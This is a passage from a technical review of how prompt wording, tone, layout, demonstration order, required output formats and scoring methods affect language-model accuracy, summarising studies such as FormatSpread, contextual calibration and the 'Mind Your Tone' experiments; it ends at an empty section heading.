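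T0++ was instruction-tuned on many datasets, but none for this inference task. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 78% both when the template asked whether the second passage was justified and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the passages were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question literally would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ was evidently doing the inference task despite the instruction.

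Webson and Pavlick also varied the answer words and found that their meaning mattered a great deal. When "no" had to stand for "implied" and "yes" for "not implied", ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points lower. Arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog" slowed learning badly, even with a good template. This rules out the explanation that the models used only the two passages.

A remark about a restaurant left text-davinci-002's accuracy at its baseline, while a remark about fish stock did not harm ALBERT's. One reason for the difference is that ALBERT was fine-tuned on labelled examples. These show what the task is, so after fine-tuning the template may be little more than constant background text. Results for T0++ support this. Without examples, its accuracy differed significantly between instructive templates and every other kind. With 16 examples, instructive templates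 no longer differed significantly from irrelevant or extremely misleading ones.

The prompt also affects the output differently in the two tasks. In the inference task, the answer is a single word whatever the template. On MultiArith, the trigger phrase determines whether the model writes out its calculations, and a sentence about the weather does not lead it to do so. Training matters as well. T0++, which was trained on the most instruction datasets, was the only model whose results differed between all the prompt categories. No experiment here varies the examples, the task and the model together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

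Both results count against the view that a model reads a prompt as an instruction and then carries it out. In one, the wrong instruction did not lower performance, and in the other, a single word and a comma worked nearly as well as a full request. The elicitation account can explain both if performance depends on whether the whole prompt, including the answer words, resembles the kind of text in which the model does the task well.

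### Large paraphrase studies

Trigger phrases are a special case, since most of them ask for slightly different things. Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrases of whole task instructions on a much larger scale. Their study covered more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). Paraphrasing changed the models' scores and rankings.

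The change in the models' ranking is the more informative finding because it means that different wordings suit different models. If some instructions were simply clearer than others, an unclear one would lower every model's score and leave the ranking roughly the same. Prompt search also suggests this, since prompts found for one model can fail to transfer to another.

Cao and colleagues (2024) measured worst-case performance with RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark that gives each query in several equivalent wordings. According to Sadrieh's summary, Llama-2-70B-chat's worst result was 9.38%, and its best was 45.48 points higher. Because the benchmark works query by query, the worst result presumably combines the worst wording of each query, and the best result combines the best wordings. If so, no single prompt would score as low as 9.38%, and the gap would widen with every wording added. The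 9.38% figure is a floor, which is useful to someone who needs every answer to be good but is a poor guide to the effect of a typical rewording.

A less extreme measure from the same study, the standard deviation across prompts, rose slightly from 0.133 for the 7B version of Llama-2-chat to 0.156 for the 70B version. The larger model did better on average, but its performance was no more stable across prompts, at least in this family of 2023 models.

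Instruction tuning does not remove sensitivity to wording either. Sun and colleagues (2024) gave instruction-tuned models valid instructions phrased in ways they had not seen in training, and Sadrieh reports that performance fell consistently. This is some of the better evidence for the imitation account, which predicts such losses. It would be stronger if the new phrasings were shown to be as clear as the old ones.

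Sadrieh's own experiments, on four models from two families, measured how much of the variation comes from an interaction between wording and question, meaning that one instruction works better on some questions and another works better on others. On average, this interaction accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and for more than 70% on two of the tasks. One wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. This fits the finding of Meincke and colleagues that large differences on single questions cancel out over a full set. It also limits what prompt search can achieve, because a search returns one phrase for all questions.

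The thesis also traces part of the problem to training. When a model trains on several phrasings of one task, the phrasings can push the same parameter in opposite directions. This happened for 57% of the parameters, and plain averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total update. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before updating nearly halved the variance per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Changes in training can therefore reduce this kind of sensitivity.

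The evidence above doesn't show which kinds of rewording matter. Wahle's *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025) divides paraphrases into types by the linguistic change they make, such as a new word or a new sentence structure. Its work on prompts covers 120 tasks and five models. When models trained on these types rewrote the instructions, results for title writing, text completion and summarization each improved by an average of 6.0% to 6.4%.

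Those gains came from rewrites intended to improve the prompt, so they do not measure the effect of an arbitrary paraphrase. Titles and summaries also have no single right answer, so the scoring method could account for some of the effect. Wahle's examples show that prompts treated as equivalent may differ in meaning. "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is a nightclub, and "I am going" and "I go" are paraphrases only in some contexts.

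### Rewording medical questions

In medicine, whether a rewording is a paraphrase or a new question can matter to a patient. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reworded cases from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, rather than the instruction. The models tested are fairly old and include GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and versions specialized for medicine.

Alkaeed made lexical and syntactic changes to medical cases. For the lexical changes, software found the medical terms in a case and replaced each with its closest synonym, so "fever" might become "pyrexia". The syntactic changes altered sentence structure. The models mostly handled simple word substitutions but often failed when the structure changed, even if they had been trained on medical text.

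In one example, a 72-year-old smoker has a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. With the original wording, the model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and gave its answer under the two requested labels. After a lexical change, it still chose the right diagnosis but used the wrong labels. After a syntactic change, it wrongly chose pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). Strict marking software might count both of these answers as failures, even though the lexical change affected only the answer's format.

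Some of the substitutions are doubtful, however. One replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument). The software accepted a substitute if its numerical representation was close enough to the original's, but related words can be close without being interchangeable. Alkaeed also cites earlier work in which "sharp chest pain" and "chest discomfort" led to conflicting diagnoses, but a doctor might treat those two complaints differently. Where the meaning has shifted, a changed answer may be correct. The findings are therefore a good reason to test medical systems on reworded cases, but weaker evidence of how often harmless rewording causes errors.

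### Rude and polite prompts

Tone has attracted more public attention than any other kind of rewording, but the best-known result about it is weak. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on fifty multiple-choice questions, each worded in five tones ranging from very polite (for example, "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to very rude ("Hey gofer, figure this out."). Average accuracy over ten runs rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for the very polite prompts to 84.8% for the very rude ones.

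A four-point difference on fifty questions amounts to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar reported that most of the differences between tones were statistically significant, but their test used the ten runs as its sample. Repeated runs show how much GPT-4o's answers to these fifty questions vary by chance, but not whether another fifty questions would give the same result. Suppose that rudeness turned two wrong answers into right ones and changed nothing else. If tone had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, both changes would go in the same direction half the time.

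Another weakness is that ChatGPT's research tool produced both the questions and the answers used for marking. Each tone also had only a few prefixes, so it is hard to separate the effect of tone from the effect of those particular words.

Dobariya and Kumar ran the fifty questions again in February 2026 and reported the rerun in a paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026).

| Tone | GPT-4o, 2025 study | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
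|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

Very rude prompts beat very polite ones by 4 points in the first study and by 0.4 in the second. Very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones in the first study but significantly better in the second. Both studies used the same questions, so these tests are not measuring a general effect of tone. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between the two studies, but in that case the original finding did not hold for the changed model.

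The second paper also reports a better experiment, which used 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added sycophantic and threatening tones. Scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied by 2 points or less across tones. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with neutral prompts and 71.2% with threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell to 60.5% with flattery, about 10 points below neutral. Flash Lite gave the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar tested for significance across questions instead of runs, and the loss from flattery was far too large to be due to chance. Tone, or at least these flattering prefixes, therefore affected that model in that set-up.

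Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) used the same 570 questions and the same models in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. This time they told every model to reason step by step before answering. They also wrote new prefixes of similar length, one for each tone.

| Model | Lowest and highest accuracy, first MMLU experiment | Lowest and highest accuracy, with step-by-step instruction |
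|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3–81.3% | 87.8–89.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.2–82.4% | 86.2–87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4–90.7% | 87.7–90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5–73.0% | 85.3–88.3% |

The two large effects shrank. GPT-5-nano's spread fell from 11 points to less than 1, and Flash Lite's fell from 12 to 3. Written steps may make a model less sensitive to the words around a question, but the new prefixes could also be responsible. Testing the two changes separately would show which one reduced the spread.

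Other studies of tone have not consistently shown whether rudeness helps or hurts. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared three tones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary, very rude prompts generally did slightly worse, but the losses were significant only on some humanities tasks. They also cite a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues that tested eight prompts of varying politeness. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest and 75.8% with the politest, and its best and worst scores both came from prompts of intermediate politeness.

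The July 2026 study's main finding is that tone changed the length of the models' answers by up to 44.3%, and hence their cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the study in Fortune in November, along with the original 84.8%, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*. Kumar told the magazine that rude and threatening language leads to shorter responses and polite or flattering language to longer ones.

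The data don't fit that pattern neatly. Threats produced the longest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neutral prompts produced the shortest from Flash Lite, the model behind the 44.3% figure. The prefixes also differ in more than tone. The rude one forbids "any extra text", the very rude one forbids commentary, and the neutral one asks for a single letter, while the polite one asks the model to evaluate the question carefully. Shorter answers after the first three may therefore be a response to these instructions rather than to the tone.

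## Tests that change layout, order and output format

Two instructions that look equivalent may differ slightly in meaning, which makes the tone studies hard to interpret. Changing a colon, a capital letter or the order of the examples is much less likely to change the meaning, so any resulting change in accuracy is probably due to surface form.

### How FormatSpread works

Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that uses their grammar of equivalent layouts to estimate the spread for a task. It treats a format as a series of fields, each with a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. It can change capitals, separators, option numbering and what comes between fields, such as a comma or a new line.

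A few rules keep the formats natural and consistent. A separator used twice in the original format changes in both places, and if the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. The table shows one question in two equivalent formats, adapted from an example in the paper.

| Part of the prompt | First format | Second format |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Which word (A or B) comes first in the sentence? | Which word (I or II) comes first in the sentence? |
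| Sentence | Over the lazy dog | Over the lazy dog |
| Options | CHOICE (A): lazy; CHOICE (B): dog | Choice (I): lazy; Choice (II): dog |
| Answer field | ANSWER: | Answer: |

Trying 320 formats on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers for a single task. FormatSpread works within a smaller budget by concentrating on the formats most likely to be the best or the worst:

1. It draws a random sample of formats.
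2. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's unknown accuracy. After S right answers to N questions, this is Beta(α + S, β + N − S), where α and β encode a starting guess based on the accuracy of the task's original format.
3. It draws one random number from each distribution and picks the format with the highest number. It tries that format on a small batch of new questions and updates the distribution.
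4. After half the budget, it looks for the worst format instead, picking the lowest number each time. It keeps all the earlier results.
5. It subtracts the accuracy of the worst format from that of the best to get the spread.

This method, Thompson sampling, soon stops testing mediocre formats. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats gave an estimate within 4 points.

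### Spread by model and task

Sclar and colleagues varied only the prompt's layout on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. In a first run with ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across several small LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. The largest spread was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. They then tested two larger models with 320 formats per task, using one demonstration for LLaMA-2-70B.

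| Model | Median spread | Spread exceeded on a quarter of tasks | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 17.1 points | 29.2 points | 87.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 points | 14.8 points | 56.2 points |

The effect persisted in larger models, in the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B, and with more demonstrations. With five demonstrations instead of one, LLaMA-2-70B still had a spread of at least 31 points on a quarter of the tasks. GPT-3.5 was clearly steadier than LLaMA-2-70B, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify the reason. All these models date from 2023 or earlier.

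Some of the largest effects came from a single change. Each row below is a different task.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Label two sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Remove the space after "input::" and "output::" | 41.8% | 61.6% |
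| Put "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Put "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

These examples were chosen because they are striking. Across all tasks, about 11% of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more under the same scoring method.

No simple rule explains which format works best. Adding a space or using capitals helped on one task and hurt on another. When Sclar and colleagues made two single changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, the same rate that random shuffling would give. The best format also depended on the model. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

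These results are hard to explain with the teaching account, since a colon gives the model no method for doing the task. They also count against a simple version of the imitation account, in which accuracy falls as a prompt departs from common text. The layout with "Passage:" is surely the more common one, yet it scored 4.3%.

The task has four possible labels, so random guessing would get about 25%. A model that scores 4.3% is probably giving the same wrong label to nearly every passage. If so, the colon biased the model towards one label rather than stopping it from understanding the text. Under a different scoring method, the order of the two formats reversed, with 61.2% for the version with colons and 33.2% for the one without.

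A prompt's layout can also be detected from the model's internal state. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on LLaMA-2-7B's state just before it began its answer to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task analysed. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart tended to have larger spreads in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.42 for one demonstration and 0.56 for five. This suggests that format shifts the model's state in a consistent way, even though its effect on accuracy is hard to predict.

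### The order of the demonstrations

The order of demonstrations in a prompt can tip a model towards one label. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-3 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that are either positive or negative. They put four labelled reviews in the prompt and tried every possible order. Depending on the order, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

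The order of even two demonstrations changed the model's score. It scored 88.5% when a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of an independent film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

Both results come from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, the smallest that Zhao and colleagues used. The 175-billion-parameter version averaged 93.6% on SST-2 with four demonstrations and varied much less, so the range is a poor guide to how the full-size model behaved on this task. The larger model was still unstable on other tasks.

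Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases:

- **Frequent labels.** The model favours labels that appear often in the demonstrations. This is one reason why accuracy sometimes fell when they went from no demonstrations to one: the model kept repeating the only label it had seen.
- **Recent labels.** The model favours labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive reviews followed by one negative review, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative, so recency can outweigh frequency.
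- **Common words.** The model favours labels that are common in its training text. On a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

A model biased towards one label may still be able to distinguish the classes. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled many negative reviews as positive, but it generally gave "positive" a higher probability for reviews that were positive than for those that were negative. Raising the cut-off for that label from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate.

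Zhao and colleagues corrected the bias without labelled data. They replaced the test review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label a probability of 50%, but in their example GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability on the real review by its probability on the meaningless input, and picks the label with the highest result.

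Suppose the model gives a new review 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative", so its uncalibrated answer is "positive". Calibration divides each probability by the model's bias toward that label, which gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the answer becomes "negative". Subtracting the bias instead of dividing by it worked better when the model had to generate an answer from its whole vocabulary.

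The table shows results with four demonstrations. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five random sets of demonstrations. AGNews is a dataset of news articles labeled by topic, and TREC is a dataset of questions labeled by type.

| Task | GPT-3 version | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 175B | 61.0% (10.9) | 85.9% (1.3) |
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 59.1% (10.2) | 79.9% (7.8) |
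| SST-2 | 175B | 93.6% (3.3) | 94.3% (1.0) |
| TREC | 2.7B | 25.8% (11.5) | 38.6% (13.2) |

Calibration that used no information about the task raised accuracy on AGNews by 25 points, so much of what looked like poor ability was a bias towards certain labels. But the last row shows that calibration can raise average accuracy without making results more stable.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the orders that performed badly led to very unbalanced predictions, as the bias explanation implies. Calibration raised accuracy a great deal, but here too the differences between orders remained large.

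Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next largest. The rank correlation of the orders between the 2.7B and 175B versions of GPT-3 was 0.05. The models' biases must differ in strength or direction, because a universal preference for the latest label would make the same orders good for every model.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to choose an order without labelled data. The model generates its own example inputs and labels them under each order. The method keeps the orders whose predicted labels are most evenly spread, measured by the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of predictions for each label. On SST-2, this raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for the best orders chosen with the true labels. The method never uses the correct labels, so its success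 is more evidence that label bias causes much of the damage. It would work less well on a task where one label really is much more common.

*Order Matters* (2025) compared the effects of choosing different demonstrations and of reordering the same ones. It confirmed earlier findings that order has a significant effect, and concluded that it is hard to find an order that works well universally.

### Why order mattered less with written steps

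Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on Google's LaMDA models with the demonstrations in five random orders and found no large differences in the results. To save computation, they used a single order for every other model.

One possible reason is that arithmetic answers are numbers, and eight demonstrations usually have several different ones, so there is no frequent or recent label to copy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because order also affected tasks with open answers. When GPT-3 completed facts such as a person's birthplace, it overused the answers from the last two demonstrations by 14 and 16 points, compared with about 8 points for each of the first two.

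The written steps may also make the answer less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. With a direct prompt, the closest pattern for the model to follow is the demonstrations' answers, whereas a model writing a chain of thought has just produced "3 + 6 =", which is a much stronger cue for a particular number. Model size is a third possibility, since the largest LaMDA has 137 billion parameters and the order effect on SST-2 was also small in the largest GPT-3. Testing the same large model on yes-or-no questions, with and without steps, would help to separate these explanations.

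### Required output formats

Developers often want a model's answer in a format that other software can read, commonly JSON, in which each piece of information has a named field, such as "reason" or "answer". The list of required fields is called a schema. Unlike the edits above, a required output format changes what the model has to write, so it can affect the chain of thought directly.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with three ways of getting structured output. The strictest, JSON mode, uses constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break JSON syntax. The second only instructs the model to use the format. In the third, the model answers freely and then converts its answer to the format. The researchers used nine variations of each prompt.

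The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K when the prompt only instructed the model to use JSON. The last column shows how many JSON replies the researchers' software could not read.

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema | Unreadable JSON replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
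| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning and that unreadable replies are not the main cause of the lower scores. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no unreadable replies. But Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points with 60% of its replies unreadable, and Llama 3 8B lost 26 points with 23% unreadable. Broken JSON could explain most of the loss in these two models, in which case their reasoning may have been largely intact.

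### Answer first, reasoning second

On the task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in free text, 25.2% when told to use JSON and 1.8% in JSON mode. The JSON-mode score was so low because the model gave its answer before reasoning. Tam and colleagues found that every reply in that mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field.

A language model generates each token using only the text before it, so if it fills in the answer first, it cannot use the reasoning steps it writes afterward. JSON mode had in effect turned a chain-of-thought prompt into a direct one. The score fits this explanation, since the older text-davinci-002 also failed almost every item of a similar task with direct prompting. Wei and colleagues had also found that the steps did not help when they deliberately put them after the answer.

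The ideal test would swap the two fields and keep everything else the same. Tam and colleagues did not report one, but they tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI feature that forces the output to match a given schema.

| Task | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
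| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The enforced schema, the strictest format, beat JSON mode on all three tasks and free text on one. This is evidence against the idea that strictness itself harms reasoning, although many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between prompts.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which GPT-4o mini had to answer hard maths problems with a function call. A function call contains only the values that a piece of software needs. Accuracy was 10%, compared with about 60% for an ordinary chain of thought, because in practice the model wrote no reasoning before the call. Accuracy was about 9 points lower with OpenAI's basic JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, and that difference was not statistically significant.

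In the same experiment, a detailed JSON instruction lowered accuracy by 26 points even though the replies were longer than an ordinary chain of thought, so missing steps do not explain every loss. When the model could reason first and format afterwards, it recovered 87% of the lost performance, and Claude Haiku recovered 80%. Small models are especially vulnerable, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests this is because they need to write down partial results, which a rigid schema makes them fit into fields and quotation marks designed for software. The output can then be valid JSON but contain a wrong answer.

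### The dispute over constrained decoding

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) disputes that blocking tokens harms a model. It argues that if the prompt asks for a format and the constraint allows exactly that format, the constraint removes only invalid replies and so should do no harm. In its experiments, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and output format.

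This is compatible with most of Tam and colleagues' data because the two papers make different comparisons. Tam and colleagues compared reasoning inside JSON with reasoning in free text. *Constrained Decoding* accepts that JSON can do worse in that comparison, but its own claim is about what happens once the format is fixed. The condition about matching the prompt also matters, because if the prompt calls for free text, a constraint can force the model into wording it would otherwise rarely produce, and the text that follows may be worse.

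*The Format Tax* (2026) separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. It covers ten models, four output formats and four tasks, including competition maths and logic puzzles. Open-weight models lost accuracy with structured output in most combinations of model, task and format, with or without constrained decoding. Much of the loss therefore comes from asking for the format. Letting the model reason freely first recovered most of the loss. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy, so structured output does not always reduce it. Their makers may have trained them on far more structured output, or the models may simply be more capable, and this result fits both explanations.

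Format constraints can help when a task needs no written steps. Tam and colleagues gave models a patient's details and asked them to choose among 49 diseases. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when told to use JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. They suggest that restricting the output reduced errors in choosing from the list. This is consistent with the comparisons of prompts with and without step-by-step instructions, where steps helped mainly with calculation.

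### Averaging and calibration

Attempts to remove a model's sensitivity to layout also test explanations of it. If the sensitivity comes from a bias in the final choice of label, correcting the output should reduce it. A deeper cause may require changing the model itself.

Voronov and colleagues proposed template ensembles, which put the same question to a model in several formats and average the predictions. Averaging tends to smooth out differences whatever their cause, so a steadier ensemble score is weak evidence about why formats matter. Each extra format also requires another run of the model.

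Calibration is a more revealing test because it corrects only the bias towards certain labels. Zhao and colleagues also applied it to 15 prompt formats for SST-2, using the same demonstrations in each. It raised the average and worst accuracy and narrowed the differences between formats, so label bias seems to cause part of the format effect as well as part of the order effect. A later method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the model's predictions on a batch of real, unlabelled questions instead of from "N/A". The batch needs a reasonable mix of labels. Neither method has an obvious equivalent for long written solutions, which have no fixed list of labels to correct.

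In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of reducing prompt sensitivity, including fine-tuning and methods that leave the model unchanged, on 52 tasks and eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Fine-tuning tests a different explanation, that sensitivity comes only from unfamiliar prompts. If so, training on varied prompts should remove most of it.

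### Training on many prompts

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. Their prompts differed in wording as well as structure, so their results cover more than layout.

Training on several prompts per dataset generally beat training on one. The small models did best with one of the simplest methods, which used only one prompt template in each training batch. On Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct text. Mixing all the templates for an example in one batch worked less well because their updates partly cancelled out. Sadrieh's thesis had described this problem, and its solution was to find the direction in which most templates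 move each parameter and average only the updates in that direction.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two methods that directly reward consistency. One penalizes a model for giving different output probabilities under equivalent prompts, and the other pushes the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together. Both mostly failed to beat simple training on varied prompts. The second method strongly separated equivalent from non-equivalent prompts when they were measured together with their answers, but this advantage almost disappeared when the prompts were measured alone. The models had learned to be consistent in the training set-up but had not learned to ignore the form of a prompt in general.

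After every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance. This failure fits the imitation account better than calibration's success does, because the models became more consistent mainly on material like their training data. But the largest models had 8 billion parameters, and the tests mostly used short answers, so the result may not hold for larger models or for written reasoning.

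In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned 11,842 multiple-choice items into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each. They counted an item as solved in a given form if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right.

Training GLM4-9B on all four forms of the items raised the share it solved in all four from 12.1% to 19.6%. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone barely improved consistency, so the variety of forms mattered more than the amount of training. Rewriting about 30% of the training items often gave most of the benefit.

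Liu, Zheng and colleagues measure robustness as the number of items solved in all four forms divided by the number solved in at least one. That ratio rose by 35%, while the share solved in all four forms rose by 62%. The model therefore also solved about 20% more items in at least one form, so part of the improvement was in accuracy rather than consistency.

The four forms also differ in difficulty. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions will get at least two out of three right half the time, but it can rarely guess the answer to an open question. Many items that a model solves in one form and fails in another may therefore have been solved by luck, and no amount of format training should make the model solve those in all four.

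## How scoring creates or hides sensitivity

The differences in performance found by rewording and reformatting prompts all depend on how the researchers scored the answers. If a new prompt leads a model to give the same correct answer in a different form, and the scoring method doesn't recognize it, measured accuracy falls even though the model's answers are no worse. Researchers can check for this by rescoring the same outputs with another method.

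### Three ways to mark an answer

Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed list of answers, such as A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, regardless of what the model would write. Pattern matching applies a fixed rule to the written reply, such as taking the first number or the words after "The answer is". In the third method, a second language model, the judging model, receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer.

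In an example from Hua and colleagues, the correct answer is "50 years" and the model loses marks for writing "Fifty years". That benchmark is usually scored by word overlap, using F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. Here both are one half, so the reply scores 0.5. If another prompt leads the model to write "50 years", the score doubles to 1.

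### Likelihoods of answers the model would not write

Likelihood scoring has a different weakness. It returns a choice even when the model would have written something else. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, asked models to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly after seeing only a short note about a passage. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prompt quoted the question in full, including its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D.

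In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five permitted numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. Likelihood scoring divides each number's probability by that combined total, so the result still looked like an ordinary forecast. When the model wrote freely, it produced "A" and then "50" on the next line. It had followed both instructions in order, but the scorer had measured the numbers' probabilities where the model put the "A", not on the next line.

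On 118 of 120 items, the reply began with an answer letter instead of a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 49% of the time, no better than chance. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised this to 62%. Deleting the quoted question's closing instruction also stopped all three models from starting with a letter. That instruction was unrelated to the forecast, but its presence could determine whether the score measured a forecast at all. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before trusting a likelihood score.

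Two earlier papers found a milder version of the problem in ordinary multiple-choice tests. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the answer instruction-tuned models then wrote. The two often disagreed, and the first token was more sensitive to the prompt's format. *Look at the Text* (2024) altered the questions in various ways and found that written answers were more robust than first tokens. The exception was a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers. For that model, the two methods were about equally robust, as one would expect if the mismatch caused the extra sensitivity.

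### The phrase that extracts the answer

Extraction problems go back to the first zero-shot chain-of-thought results. Kojima and colleagues used two sets of extraction phrases in their experiments. One set named the expected format, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is", and the other used only "The answer is". With step-by-step prompting, the phrase followed the model's reasoning and began with "Therefore". The table shows six of their tasks.

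| Task | Direct, format named | Direct, plain phrase | Steps, format named | Steps, plain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 12.7% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| Coin Flip | 12.8% | 53.8% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 72.6% | 64.6% | 64.0% |
| Date Understanding | 49.3% | 33.6% | 67.5% | 61.8% |
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 22.7% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 12.5% | 40.7% | 40.5% |

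The plain phrase removes the gain from written steps on StrategyQA but leaves a large gain on Coin Flip. Both tasks have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. On Coin Flip, the model scored near that level without written steps and got most answers right with them. On StrategyQA, it did little better than guessing with or without them.

The plain phrase did not favour direct prompting on every task. On Date Understanding, a multiple-choice task, it lowered the direct-prompting score by 16 points, which widened the gain from step-by-step prompting. The model may have written a date instead of an option letter because the phrase did not mention letters.

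These results don't isolate the effect of scoring, because in direct prompting the extraction phrase is part of the prompt and can change the answer as well as its form. In step-by-step prompting, the phrase comes after the model has written its reasoning and only prompts it to state the conclusion. This may be why the step-by-step scores in the table moved by less than 6 points while the direct scores moved by up to 42.

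The next stage, pattern matching, can also give undeserved credit. For multiple-choice questions, Kojima and colleagues took the first capital option letter in the extracted answer. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model answered "B, C, and D", which counted as B, the correct answer. On arithmetic tasks, "probably 375 and 376" would similarly count as 375.

### A rule that fails when the model writes steps

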